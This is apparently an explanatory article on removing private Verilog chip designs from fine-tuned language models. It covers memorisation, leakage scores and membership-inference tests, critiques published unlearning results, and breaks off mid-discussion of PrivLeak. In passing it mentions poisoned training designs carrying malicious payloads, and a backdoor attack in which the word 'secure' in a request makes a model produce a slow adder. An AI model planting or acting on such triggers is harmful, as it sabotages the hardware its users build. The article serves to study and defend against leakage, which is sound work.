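# Removing Private Chip Designs from Language Models: How Well Unlearning Works and How Forgetting Can Be Checked

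## How chip designs get into a language model, and what forgetting them would mean

Since about 2023, engineers have used large language models to write the code that describes digital circuits. Further training on good circuit designs makes a model better at this. Many of the best designs are chip companies' secrets, and a model trained on a secret design can later reproduce all or part of it for anyone who sends a suitable request. Machine unlearning techniques remove chosen training data from a finished model without retraining it from scratch. Research on language models has mostly applied them to ordinary text, such as personal details and copyrighted books, and only a few groups have tried them on circuits.

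### Circuits written as text

A digital circuit consists of registers, which hold bits, and logic gates, which compute new bits from old ones. A clock signal ticks at a steady rate, and at each tick the registers take in whatever values the gates have just worked out. Designers seldom draw the gates. They write a description at register-transfer level (RTL), which sets out the registers and the logic between them, and software translates that description into gates. The most common language for RTL is Verilog. Here is a complete Verilog module, a counter that runs from 0 to 15 and starts over:

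```verilog
module counter4 (
  input  wire       clk,
  input  wire       rst_n,
  output reg  [3:0] count
);
  always @(posedge clk or negedge rst_n)
    if (!rst_n) count <= 4'd0;
    else        count <= count + 4'd1;
endmodule
```

The first lines name the module, its clock and reset inputs, and its output, the four-bit register `count`. The `always` block adds one to `count` at each rising edge of the clock, unless the reset signal is low, in which case `count` goes back to zero.

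Much of this text is fixed grammar. *When Forgetting Builds Reliability* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that Verilog relies on recurring patterns, especially `always` blocks, so two engineers working independently may write nearly the same counter. In the rest of the text, a single symbol can change what the circuit does. Changing a counter's `+` to `-` makes it count down. The symbol `<=` makes registers update at the same moment, while `=` makes them update one after the other, so `a <= b; b <= a;` swaps two registers and `a = b; b = a;` leaves both with the same value. *CircuitGuard* (Mashnoor, Akyash and colleagues, 2025) includes this kind of mistake among the small edits that can change a circuit drastically.

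Companies reuse their good modules from one chip to the next. A reusable block that its owner treats as confidential property is called design IP (intellectual property). *VeriLeaky* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 703 such modules at New York University, built over years of research projects that ended in manufactured chips. About a third are cryptography accelerators.

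### Why a firm trains a model on its own designs

Good public Verilog is scarce. Semiconductor companies own most of the well-organised design data and almost never share it, and what people can collect from the internet is messy, according to Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *RTLCoder*. They therefore had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write the data. They prompted it for a few hundred circuit keywords, then for design tasks based on those keywords, then for five candidate solutions to each task, and kept only code that passed a syntax checker. This produced a public set of more than 27,000 pairs of instruction and code. They did not check whether the circuits did what the instructions asked, a gap that *VeriCoder* (2025) later addressed with over 125,000 functionally validated examples. Even so, a small open model trained on the RTLCoder data solved 61.2% of one set of benchmark problems on the first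 try, compared with 54.1% before that training and 46.7% for GPT-3.5. The RTLCoder set is the usual source of public data in hardware unlearning experiments.

A large chip company has better training material in its own archives, and Nvidia's ChipNeMo is the best-documented industrial case of using it. For *ChipNeMo*, Liu, Ene and colleagues (2023) collected 23.1 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of internal material, including RTL, verification code, bug reports and documentation, and trained Meta's Llama 2 models further on it. Nvidia used the resulting models as an engineering assistant, to write scripts that drive design software and to summarise bugs, and did not report using them to write RTL. But design source code made up about half of the text the team gathered, and about a quarter of the training tokens even after the team cut back on code in favour of documentation. One stated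 reason for customising a model was security, since engineers who use an outside company's model have to send it their designs.

That reason is weaker once the firm lets outsiders use the customised model. *VeriLeaky* considers a design house that wants to sell access to a Verilog-writing model and is tempted to train it on in-house IP. In the experiments, adding the 703 private modules to the training data raised the chance of an acceptable design in ten tries by a modest 5.43 percentage points, averaged over 27 settings. Wang and colleagues measured this on prompts that described those same modules, so some of the gain may come from the model recalling its training data.

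### How training stores a design

Given a prompt and the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, one of them is drawn, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole design $y$, made of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, in answer to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The weights, written $\theta$, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The loss on a text is the average of $-\log p$ over its tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the right token. For a single token, $-\log p$ is 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99, and 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01. A training program computes the loss on a text, works out which direction to move each weight to lower it, and moves every weight a little in that direction.

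Pre-training uses an enormous body of general text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a small, specialised set and takes far less computing time. For the largest ChipNeMo model, Liu and colleagues put pre-training at about 1.7 million GPU hours, the further training on internal documents at 20,500, and the final fine-tuning on instructions at 840.

The product formula shows that a model has a realistic chance of reproducing a long design exactly only if it gives the correct tokens probabilities close to 1. For a module of 200 tokens, a probability of 0.7 per token gives about a one in $10^{31}$ chance of producing the exact text, while 0.99 per token gives about 13%. Fine-tuning for several passes over the same module can raise the probabilities from near 0.7 to near 0.99, and researchers call the result memorisation. The design exists in the model only as a long run of high probabilities,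 so there is no Verilog file to find and delete. The weights that produce those probabilities are also used for every other module the model can write.

### The data to remove, and three models to compare

The forget set, $D_f$, contains the training examples whose influence somebody wants removed, and the retain set, $D_r$, contains those whose influence should stay. The clearest hardware set-up comes from *SALAD* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), which used the RTLCoder data as the retain set and tried four kinds of forget set, one for each reason a firm might want a model to forget. The first, and the most important to a design house, was private IP, for which the group used its own 703 modules. The second was 1,134 designs from public GitHub repositories, which stood in for withdrawn designs because somebody who publishes a design may later take back permission. The third was 206 leaked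 benchmark problems from two standard tests, which inflate a model's score when it has trained on the answers. The fourth was 835 designs with a planted malicious payload. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) describes an attack in which a word such as "secure" in a request makes the model produce a slow adder instead of a fast one.

Three models then come out of one base model, in this case Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights:

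- The sensitive model is the base model fine-tuned on $D_r$ and $D_f$ together.
- The clean model is the base model fine-tuned the same way on $D_r$ alone.
- The unlearned model is the sensitive model after an unlearning method has changed it.

The clean model is the standard for judging unlearning, because it is what the firm would have had if the designs had never been used in training. It was fine-tuned without the forget set, but its base model may have been pre-trained on public designs. When Wang and colleagues ran two detection tests on the clean model for the GitHub designs, one flagged 91% of them as probable training data and the other 39%. This is much less of a concern for in-house modules that were never shared outside the firm.

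Often the firm could simply use the clean model instead of editing the trained one. Liang and colleagues justify unlearning by the compute needed to retrain from scratch, which they put at about 1.46 million GPU hours for Llama 3.1 8B, but retraining from scratch is necessary only if the designs entered in pre-training. A firm that added its designs in fine-tuning can return to the base model and repeat the fine-tuning without them. Exact unlearning produces a model by a process that never used the forget set, while approximate unlearning edits the trained model. The case for editing is strongest when removal requests keep arriving, or when the designs went in early and much other training followed.

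### Three meanings of "forgetting"

People use the word for three different goals, and a method can reach one and miss the others.

**Suppression** means that the model no longer outputs the design. This can be done with a filter, a refusal message or a lower probability for the design's tokens. Liang and colleagues state their goal as a form of suppression, making $p(y_f\mid x_f)$ as small as possible for each forgotten design $y_f$ and its prompt $x_f$ while keeping answers to other prompts the same. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), most methods that work by adjusting the loss only suppress the material, and adversarial prompts or a different way of picking tokens may still bring it out.

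**Matching** means that the model behaves as if it had never seen the design, which is to say, like the clean model. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, puts this in terms of output distributions: the unlearned model's distribution should come as close as possible to that of a model retrained without the forgotten data. Write $p_u$ for the unlearned model and $p_c$ for the clean one. With total variation, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the goal reads:

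$$\max_x\ \tfrac12\sum_y\bigl|\,p_u(y\mid x)-p_c(y\mid x)\,\bigr|\ \le\ \varepsilon$$

The sum runs over all possible outputs $y$, and the maximum over all prompts, including the exact prompts from the forget set. The number $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. If it is 0.02, someone guessing from a single answer which of the two models wrote it can be right at most 51% of the time. Many answers together reveal more, so a tolerance that looks small for one query may be too loose for a service that answers millions. A tolerance of zero would be too strict, because two clean models trained with different random seeds already differ slightly. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) accordingly defines exact unlearning as producing outputs that are statistically indistinguishable from those of a model trained without the data.

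Suppressing a private module is a different goal from matching a clean model, as the counter above shows. A clean model asked for a 4-bit counter will write something very like that module, because there are few sensible ways to write one. If the module is in the forget set, an objective that drives its probability towards zero moves the model away from the clean one, which researchers call over-forgetting. This is a practical problem in Verilog. In *SALAD*, the clean model reproduced about 38% of the text of the private modules, which its fine-tuning had never included, compared with 45% for the sensitive model. An unlearned model that scores near zero has therefore forgotten too much. Refusals can also differ from what a clean model would do. According to *Position* (2026), a retrained model might answer from the data it kept, answer in part, or fail without refusing.

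**Erasure** means that the weights carry no recoverable trace. The formal version compares weights instead of outputs. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) the condition is

$$\hat\theta\ \approx\ \mathcal A(D\setminus D_f),$$

where $\hat\theta$ are the unlearned weights, $\mathcal A$ is the training algorithm and $D\setminus D_f$ is the training data without the forget set.

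A system can easily match the clean model's answers without erasing the private designs. It can keep the sensitive model unchanged and use a switch to send every request that touches those designs to the clean model. If the switch works, the user sees only clean answers to those requests. An edited model can similarly retain a design that no prompt brings out but a little more training restores. The survey on cyber defence ranks equivalence to a retrained model as the highest level of forgetting, above a weakening of internal traces. That ranking is right only if "equivalence" covers what happens when somebody trains the model further or inspects its weights, as well as its answers to prompts. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) similarly distinguishes removing data's influence on the weights from suppressing information in the outputs, and warns against treating the two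 as interchangeable when the aim is to comply with a law.

A good match is enough for a company that runs the model only on its own servers and keeps the weights private. A company that ships the weights to customers needs erasure, which outsiders can check only to a limited extent.

### Why a secret circuit is a harder case than a novel

A secret circuit is valuable to its owner because competitors do not have it. Disclosing it to even one competitor can end that advantage, and unlearning after the leak does not restore the secret. By contrast, if a model prints a chapter of a published novel, the owner has a grievance but keeps the copyright. Leaked personal data, such as a medical diagnosis, cannot be recalled either, but a diagnosis or a phone number is a short fact, so a tester can search the model's answers for it.

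With a circuit there may be no matching string to search for. Here is the counter again:

```verilog
module ctr (input ck, input r, output [3:0] q);
  reg  [3:0] s;
  wire [3:0] n = {s[3]^(s[2]&s[1]&s[0]), s[2]^(s[1]&s[0]), s[1]^s[0], ~s[0]};
  always @(posedge ck or negedge r)
    if (!r) s <= 4'b0000; else s <= n;
  assign q = s;
endmodule
```

Every name has changed and the addition has become individual gates, yet the two circuits behave identically at every clock tick. A customer who got this version of a valuable module would therefore have a working copy of it. Mashnoor and colleagues' main objection to earlier work is that it relied on overlap in wording or meaning, which can miss such copies. Formal equivalence checking is stricter because it mathematically compares what two circuits do, whatever their code looks like. In *VeriLeaky*, Wang and colleagues used it alongside a comparison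 of code structure. They ran it with Synopsys Formality, a commercial tool that compares two designs at their ports and at each register.

Two circuits can be formally equivalent without sharing a secret. The function of a block is often public, as with a standard encryption algorithm, and the secret is in how the designer split the work into stages, saved area, or met the timing. Comparing registers as well as ports helps, because the placement of registers reflects how the designer divided the work. A match could still come from common practice rather than the private design, so the tester also has to give the clean model the same prompt and see whether it writes the same circuit.

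## How much of a private design a fine-tuned model gives back

To test whether a model has memorised a private module, a tester prompts it with a description of the module and compares the answer with the original. Researchers who work on hardware models have mostly scored that comparison by how much of the text reappears, how similar the structure of the code is, or whether the two circuits do the same thing. These scores can give opposite results for the same pair of designs, so a leakage percentage means little without knowing which score produced it.

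### Three scores on a small example

This module takes three one-bit votes and outputs the majority (`&` means AND, `|` means OR):

```verilog
module vote (input a, input b, input c, output y);
  assign y = (a & b) | (a & c) | (b & c);
endmodule
```

Suppose it is the private design, and a model answers the prompt with this:

```verilog
module m3 (output q, input r, s, t);
  wire u;
  assign {q, u} = r + s + t;
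endmodule
```

`m3` adds the three bits into a two-bit number and outputs the upper bit, which is 1 exactly when the sum is 2 or 3. It gives the same output as `vote` for all eight combinations of inputs. Now suppose a different model answers with the original text, except that the last `&` has become `|`:

```verilog
module vote (input a, input b, input c, output y);
  assign y = (a & b) | (a & c) | (b | c);
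endmodule
```

The output is now 1 whenever `b` or `c` is 1, so a single vote can win.

The text score is ROUGE-L, which Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, introduced for grading machine-written summaries against human ones. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), meaning the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. For a private design $y$ and a model's output $\hat y$, the recall version is

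$$\text{ROUGE-L recall}=\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(y,\hat y)}{|y|},$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the private design. Wang and colleagues use this formula in *SALAD*, where they call it Forget ROUGE.

The result depends on what counts as a word. According to its *ROUGE Score* documentation, TorchMetrics, a common Python implementation, replaces every character other than letters and digits with a space by default. This suits English summaries, but it deletes every operator in Verilog. Under this rule `vote` has 19 words, and `m3` shares four of them in order (`module`, `input`, `assign`, `endmodule`). If each symbol also counts as a word, `vote` has 38 words and `m3` shares 12.

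| Model's answer | Letters and digits only | Symbols included | Same behaviour as `vote` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `m3` | 4/19 = 21% | 12/38 = 32% | yes |
| `vote` with one operator changed | 19/19 = 100% | 37/38 = 97% | no |

So the working copy scores low, while the broken one scores 97% or 100%. Wang and colleagues do not state which rule they used for *SALAD*. Google's *ROUGE score* package can also strip English word endings, which would make signals named `request` and `requests` identical.

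The formula also does not penalize gaps. In Lin's own example, the sequences A B C D H I K and A H B K C I D get the same score against A B C D E F G, although only the first matches it in an unbroken run. In Verilog, scattered keywords such as `input`, `reg` and `always` in the usual order therefore score as high as a copied block of the same length. And because the formula divides only by the length of the private design, extra output does not lower the score.

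For structure, researchers have used Dolos, a tool from Ghent University. *Discovering and exploring cases of educational source code plagiarism with Dolos* (2024) presents it as a way for teachers to catch copied homework. The blog post by asawo, *Measuring code similarity*, sets out the steps. Dolos parses each file into a syntax tree, which records how declarations, assignments and expressions nest inside one another. It cuts the tree's contents into short overlapping runs, turns each run into a number, and keeps a selection of those numbers as the file's fingerprints. The similarity of files $a$ and $b$ is

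$$\text{sim}(a,b)=\frac{S_a+S_b}{T_a+T_b},$$

where $T_a$ is the number of fingerprints in $a$ and $S_a$ is how many of them also occur in $b$. Renaming signals leaves the shape of the tree alone, so this score should hold up against the easiest disguise. It should do much less well with `m3`, whose tree contains an addition where `vote` has five AND and OR operations. The version of `vote` with one changed operator has almost the same tree as the original.

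Formal equivalence is the only one of the three that concerns behaviour. For each pair of matching ports or registers, Synopsys Formality tries to prove that the logic feeding them computes the same thing. The proof succeeds for `m3` if the tester has specified that `r`, `s`, `t` and `q` correspond to `a`, `b`, `c` and `y`. It fails for the altered `vote` on its only output. In practice, the pairing can go wrong. Wang and colleagues report in *VeriLeaky* that Formality sometimes counts ports with different names as mismatches even when they do the same job. Moving registers in a copy can cause a similar problem, because some may then have no counterpart in the original.

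*Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* (2025), a review of the field, recommends tests that combine functional similarity with a record of where code came from, to distinguish reuse of a standard interface from theft. None of the three scores distinguishes the two.

### CircuitGuard's nine-part score

Mashnoor and colleagues built a broader score for *CircuitGuard*, to measure the effect of their method of steering a model away from memorised designs. It describes each design by nine sets of features:

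- a numerical summary of the whole text, from a language model that places similar passages close together
- patterns in the syntax tree
- circuit-level counts, such as the number of modules and clocked blocks
- the numbers of inputs and outputs
- timing and control features, such as pipeline stages and `if` statements
- recurring design patterns, such as multiplexers and shifters
- counts of operators
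- naming habits
- the size, density and depth of the graphs that trace control and data through the circuit

The program turns each set into a list of numbers, scales the list to length 1, multiplies it by a weight $w_i$ and joins all nine end to end. The similarity of two designs is the cosine of the angle between their joined lists. Since every part has length 1 before weighting, the result works out to a weighted average of the nine separate similarities $c_i$:

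$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_i w_i^2\,c_i}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

What the score measures therefore depends on the weights. A large weight on the text summary makes it mostly a text score, while a large weight on the port counts would make it rate any two modules with the same interface as closely related. Mashnoor and colleagues do not give the weights in their paper, but they have released their code.

The score can detect a copy that keeps the original's ports, pipeline and control structure but changes the names. It can also rank a collection of designs by similarity to one query, so a firm could search its archive for the few designs closest to a suspicious output and run the slower formal check on only those.

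None of the score's nine parts computes what a circuit does, so the recipe does not support Mashnoor and colleagues' claim that the score captures functional equivalence as well as structure. In the voting example, `vote` contains three `&` and two `|`, and the altered version has two and three. If the program counts each operator separately, the cosine for that part is 12/13, or 0.92. With equal weights and no change in the other eight parts, the total is about 0.99, even though the altered circuit gives wrong answers. `m3` is a correct copy but shares no operators with `vote`, so it gets a zero on the operator part.

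The paper reports no comparison of the score with formal equivalence or with engineers' judgements of which designs are copies, and it lists formal verification as future work. Mashnoor and colleagues took the roughly 300 modules they marked as proprietary from open sources, so Llama's pre-training data may have included some of them, and the paper gives no figure for a clean model.

### What VeriLeaky measured

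The main evidence on leakage of real private designs comes from *VeriLeaky*. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the public RTLCoder data together with their 703 in-house modules. They trained nine versions, combining one, two or three passes over the data with learning rates of $10^{-4}$, $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-6}$. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. They ran each version at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, which makes 27 settings in all. A lower temperature makes the model choose its most probable tokens more often.

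The testers deliberately used worst-case prompts. They asked for each module in the exact words that had accompanied it in training, including its name, ports and high-level comments, which an outsider would seldom know in full. They then compared each answer with the private original using both Dolos and Formality.

For Dolos, an answer counted as leaked if its similarity was at least 0.6. At the worst setting, 267 of the 703 modules (37.98%) reached that threshold. The table gives the percentages for the two smaller learning rates.

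| Learning rate | Passes over the data | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 0.8 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 1 | 27.03% | 25.32% | 13.51% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 2 | 32.72% | 28.73% | 24.47% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 3 | 37.98% | 35.99% | 31.01% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 1 | 29.87% | 24.18% | 13.66% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 2 | 29.02% | 22.76% | 14.51% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 3 | 32.01% | 24.61% | 15.65% |

Most of this is what memorisation would produce. More passes over the designs mostly raise the rate, and so does a lower temperature, which favours the text the model finds most likely. But a single pass at the smallest learning rate, which could hardly make a model memorise 703 modules, already gives almost 30% at the lowest temperature. Wang and colleagues did not run the leakage tests on a model without the private data, so it is unknown how much of that 30% comes from the private designs. A prompt that lists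 every port already determines much of a short module's structure.

The formal-equivalence figures ranged from 18.32% to 46.53% across the 27 settings, with a mean of 32.16%. *VeriLeaky* describes the top figure in its introduction as the share of generated code that was similar to the private IP, but its method section defines the metric as the share of ports and registers that matched in each module, averaged over all modules. An average of 46% could therefore mean that the model fully reproduced nearly half the modules, or that it matched about half the ports and registers in nearly every module. Some of these points are also easy to match. For example, a register that only stores an input for one clock cycle will agree with the original in almost any competent answer.

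### The odd result at the top of the range

The 46.53% formal equivalence rate came from the lightest training in the experiment, one pass over the data at the smallest learning rate, and from the highest temperature, which gives the most random answers. If formal equivalence tracked memorisation, this setting should have scored near the bottom, as it did on the syntax-tree score, where its 13.66% was one of the lowest rates in the table. Wang and colleagues call the result an outlier and offer no explanation.

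The outlier is 14 percentage points above the mean, which is too far to be explained by chance in the selection of modules. Each module's score lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.5, and the standard error of an average over 703 independent modules is at most $0.5/\sqrt{703}$, or about 1.9 percentage points. Modules from the same research project are not fully independent, but the dependence would have to be very strong to explain the difference.

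Two explanations seem more likely. One is variation between random seeds, whose size is unknown because the paper describes no repeated runs. The other is that the formal score at this setting may have come mostly from the model's general ability, which was enough to get the easy ports and registers right. Either way, a ten-point drop in average formal equivalence after unlearning would be weak evidence that the model had forgotten anything, unless the tester had also repeated the training and measured a clean model.

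### Why zero is the wrong target

There is one place in *VeriLeaky* where a model without the private data appears, and that is the test of coding quality. The group measured quality with Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026) gives the usual way to estimate it from $n$ answers of which $c$ are correct, averaged over all problems:

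$$\text{Pass@}k=\text{average of}\left[\,1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

With ten answers of which one is correct, Pass@1 is 10%, Pass@5 is 50% and Pass@10 is 100%.

A generated circuit normally counts as correct if it passes a simulated test. Wang and colleagues could not use that check because most of their modules work only as parts of larger systems. Instead, they counted an answer as correct if Formality matched at least 80% of its ports and registers with the private module. This makes quality and leakage nearly the same measurement, because a model scores well by writing circuits that behave like the private ones.

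The best coding model, trained for three passes at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and run at a temperature of 0.6, also had the highest syntax-tree leakage. *VeriLeaky* concludes from this that high quality and direct leakage go together. They probably do, but a test that rewards resemblance to the private modules would show this link even if the model had become no better at writing other circuits.

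The same definition makes the quality test useful for a different purpose. The best model had a Pass@1 of 15.61%, and the private data accounted for 4.80 points of that. Subtracting gives the score of a model fine-tuned without the designs:

$$15.61\%-4.80\%=10.81\%$$

A model fine-tuned without the private modules matched a given module on the first try about 10.8% of the time. With ten tries, it matched 28.75% of the 703 modules, or about 200. The best model fine-tuned on them matched 40.03%, or about 280, a gain of 11.28 points.

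Wang and colleagues expected something like this, since most parts of their designs follow earlier published work to some degree. The prompts also help, because GPT-4o wrote them from the modules themselves and kept the module names and ports. One prompt for a cryptographic block lists an input called `baret_mdk`, which nearly names the method the block uses, Barrett reduction, a way of computing remainders without division. When people wrote less detailed descriptions instead, quality, meaning resemblance to the private module, fell notably. An outsider who has to guess at the wording should therefore get less back than these figures suggest.

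The text score also has a floor, which varies with the designs. Besides the 38% for the private modules, the clean model in *SALAD* reproduced 37.01% of the text of the public GitHub designs and 70.24% of the VerilogEval benchmark solutions. The sensitive models reproduced 39.69% of the GitHub designs and 84.48% of the VerilogEval solutions. Averaged over five forget sets, the sensitive models scored only 10.15 points higher than the clean model.

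With floors this high, a score of zero after unlearning would be a sign of over-forgetting. A better measure of leakage is the gap between the sensitive and clean models on the same prompts and metric. Based on the published figures, that gap is about 5 points for one try, 11 for ten tries and 7 for the text of the private modules.

Those gaps are averages, and a firm may care most about its single best design. *SALAD* also reports the average probability per token that the models assigned to the private modules, which was 51% for the clean model and 68% for the sensitive model. A model needs about 99% to have a fair chance of reproducing a long module word for word, but a handful of modules could reach that level and hardly move the average. *VeriLeaky* describes a likely example, a modular multiplier built on Barrett reduction. The model in that study reproduced it closely in both wording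 and function, although the prompt did not ask for the proprietary version.

Finding such cases requires comparing the two models module by module, with enough attempts at each. Ten attempts are too few to catch rare leaks. If a model gives back a design in 1% of attempts, ten attempts will miss it about 90% of the time, but a customer who sends a thousand requests is almost certain to get it.

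## Testing whether a design was in the training data

A fine-tuned model may reproduce a design only once in a thousand requests, so asking for the design can fail to reveal it. Membership tests avoid this problem. The tester, who already has the design, feeds its text to the model and checks whether the model gives the tokens higher probabilities than it would for unfamiliar text. This requires access to token probabilities, which a firm has for its own model but outsiders usually don't.

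The results are usually percentages, which are easy to misread. A score of 50% is supposed to mean no sign of training on the design, but in *SALAD*, a model that had never seen the private modules scored 74.56% on one of these tests.

### Scoring the least likely tokens

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, started from a simple hypothesis. A text that a model has not seen usually contains a few words to which the model gives very low probabilities, and a text from its training data contains fewer of them. An average over every token would hide the difference, especially in Verilog, where keywords and brackets are easy to predict in any module. Their score, Min-K%, therefore uses only the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities:

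$$\text{Min-K}(x)=\frac{1}{|L_k|}\sum_{t\in L_k}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $L_k$ is the set of positions of those tokens. After trying values from 10 to 50, Shi and colleagues settled on $k=20$.

Suppose a line of a private module has ten tokens, so the score uses only the two with the lowest probabilities. If the clean model gives those tokens probabilities of 0.05 and 0.02, the score is $(\ln 0.05+\ln 0.02)/2=-3.45$. If the sensitive model gives them 0.40 and 0.30, the score is $-1.06$.

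Shi and colleagues found that detection gets easier with larger models, longer texts, more repetitions of a text in training, and higher learning rates. The last two factors make chip designs used for fine-tuning easier to detect than a web page that appeared once in pre-training, though a short text such as a ten-line module is still harder to detect than a long one.

A token can have a low probability for two reasons. The model may have put nearly all its probability on a different token, or it may have spread it over many acceptable ones, such as the possible names for a signal. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, adjusted for this. At each position, their score compares the log-probability of the actual token with the average for the tokens the model might have produced there, and divides by the standard deviation:

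$$z_t=\frac{\log p(x_t)-\mu_t}{\sigma_t},\qquad \mu_t=\sum_v p(v)\log p(v),\qquad \sigma_t^2=\sum_v p(v)\bigl(\log p(v)-\mu_t\bigr)^2$$

The sums run over the whole vocabulary, and every $p$ depends on the text so far. Min-K%++ is the average of the lowest k% of the $z_t$. In this example, the actual token has a probability of 0.1 at both positions:

| Position | Other tokens the model might produce | $\log p(x_t)$ | $\mu_t$ | $\sigma_t$ | $z_t$ |
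|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal name | one at 0.2, seven at 0.1 each | −2.30 | −2.16 | 0.28 | −0.5 |
| Punctuation mark | one at 0.9 | −2.30 | −0.33 | 0.66 | −3.0 |

Min-K% treats the two positions alike. Under Min-K%++, only the second is strong evidence that the text is new to the model.

### Looking for repeated answers

Contamination detection via output distribution (CDD), which Dong and colleagues proposed in 2024, needs no probabilities. The idea is that a model that has memorised an answer will give nearly the same text every time, even when the sampling is random. The tester takes the model's most likely answer $s_0$, samples $n$ more, and finds the share that are almost identical to it:

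$$\text{share}=\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i:\ d(s_i,s_0)\le\alpha\,\ell\,\}$$

The edit distance $d$ is the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one answer into the other, and $\ell$ is the length of the longest answer. A problem counts as contaminated if the share of almost identical samples exceeds a cutoff. *VeriContaminated* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the *SALAD* group, used 50 samples and $\alpha=0.05$ but did not report the cutoff. At that $\alpha$, if the longest answer has 200 tokens, "almost identical" means within ten edits. If 20 of the 50 samples are that close, the share is 40%.

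CDD doesn't compare the model's answers with the design being tested, so a model that always writes the same 4-bit counter will look as if it memorised a particular design, even if it learned the pattern from a thousand ordinary counters.

### Turning scores into a percentage

A Min-K% score of $-1.06$ means little on its own. The tester also needs scores for a comparison group of texts that the model did not train on, and a way to measure how far apart the two groups are. The usual measure is the AUC, short for area under the ROC curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen item from the forget set $F$ scores above a randomly chosen item from the comparison set $H$:

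$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{|F|\,|H|}\sum_{f\in F}\sum_{h\in H}\mathbf 1\bigl[s(f)>s(h)\bigr]$$

The AUC is the share of pairs in which the forgotten design scores higher than the comparison design, with ties counted as half. Suppose three forgotten designs score $-1.1$, $-2.0$ and $-3.0$, and three comparison designs score $-1.5$, $-2.5$ and $-3.5$. The first forgotten design scores higher than all three comparison designs, the second scores higher than two of them, and the third scores higher than one, so the AUC is 6/9, or 67%.

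A test with an AUC of 100% separates the two groups perfectly, and so does one with an AUC of 0%, with the order reversed. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) therefore warn against unlearning too much as well as too little in *MUSE*, a benchmark for removing books and news articles from language models. If a method pushes the forgotten texts to abnormally low probabilities, those probabilities show which texts somebody wanted to remove. In *SALAD*, Wang and colleagues recommend one method for private IP partly because it brought the AUC of Min-K%++ down to 0.4%, but a tester could reverse the ranking and pick out the forgotten modules almost without error.

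An AUC of 50% means "no signal" only if the two groups are alike except in whether the model trained on them. If the forget set contains long cryptographic blocks and the comparison set contains short textbook exercises, a model that has seen neither may still predict one group more easily, and its AUC could be 30% or 70%. Lee and colleagues reduced this risk in their news data by randomly dividing BBC articles into texts to forget, texts to keep and texts the model never saw, but they caution that differences between the groups can still move the baseline away from 50%.

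### SALAD's clean model

Wang and colleagues report both tests for each of their five forget sets, two of which are the benchmarks VerilogEval (156 problems) and RTLLM (50 problems).

| Forget set | Min-K%, clean | Min-K%, sensitive | Min-K%++, clean | Min-K%++, sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTLLM | 65.23 | 65.96 | 46.31 | 53.78 |
| VerilogEval | 34.77 | 81.94 | 53.69 | 85.10 |
| Public GitHub designs | 33.24 | 48.49 | 60.58 | 81.78 |
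| Private modules | 53.28 | 80.38 | 74.56 | 89.14 |
| Malicious designs | 55.21 | 99.97 | 38.42 | 99.19 |

The appendix to *SALAD* defines Min-K% as an average log-likelihood, which can never be positive, so these percentages must be something else, probably AUCs. The clean model's scores for the two benchmarks add up to exactly 100 on both tests ($65.23+34.77$ and $46.31+53.69$). This would happen if each benchmark had served as the other's comparison set, because the chance that an RTLLM solution outscores a VerilogEval solution and the chance of the reverse must add up to 100%. Wang and colleagues do not name their comparison sets, so this is an inference, but both sums are unlikely to equal 100.00 by coincidence.

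If the inference is right, the clean model's 65.23% on RTLLM compares two benchmarks and doesn't show whether the model trained on either. RTLLM's prompts are more detailed than the other set's, and *VeriContaminated* suggests that this may raise the probabilities of the tokens that follow. RTLLM is also small. With 50 designs in one set and 156 in the other, an AUC near 65% has a standard error of nearly 5 points.

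The results for the private modules are harder to interpret because nothing in the table points to their comparison set. The clean model scores 74.56% on Min-K%++, which is higher than the average AUC of 72% that Shi and colleagues reported for Min-K% on texts that were in the training data. On Min-K%, it scores only 53.28% for these modules. For the other four forget sets, the clean model is above 50% on one test and below it on the other. A tester with only one test and no clean model could therefore reach very different conclusions depending on the test used.

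Training on the private modules raised Min-K% by 27.10 points over the clean model and Min-K%++ by 14.58, so both tests respond to training. On RTLLM, Min-K% rose by only 0.73 points, even though the sensitive model had trained on those 50 problems three times.

### PrivLeak, as defined and as calculated

Lee and colleagues designed a measure called PrivLeak to deal with uneven comparison groups. It sets the unlearned model's AUC against that of a model retrained without the forgotten data:

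$$\text{PrivLeak}=\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

If both models score 60%, PrivLeak is zero, as it should be, even though neither score is 50%. In *SALAD*, Wang and colleagues define PrivLeak more simply, as the difference between the two AUCs. Under either definition, the clean model should score zero if it serves as the retrained model, but in their table its scores range from −30.46 to 33.52.

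Almost the whole PrivLeak column follows a different formula:

$$2\times(50-\text{Min-K\%})$$

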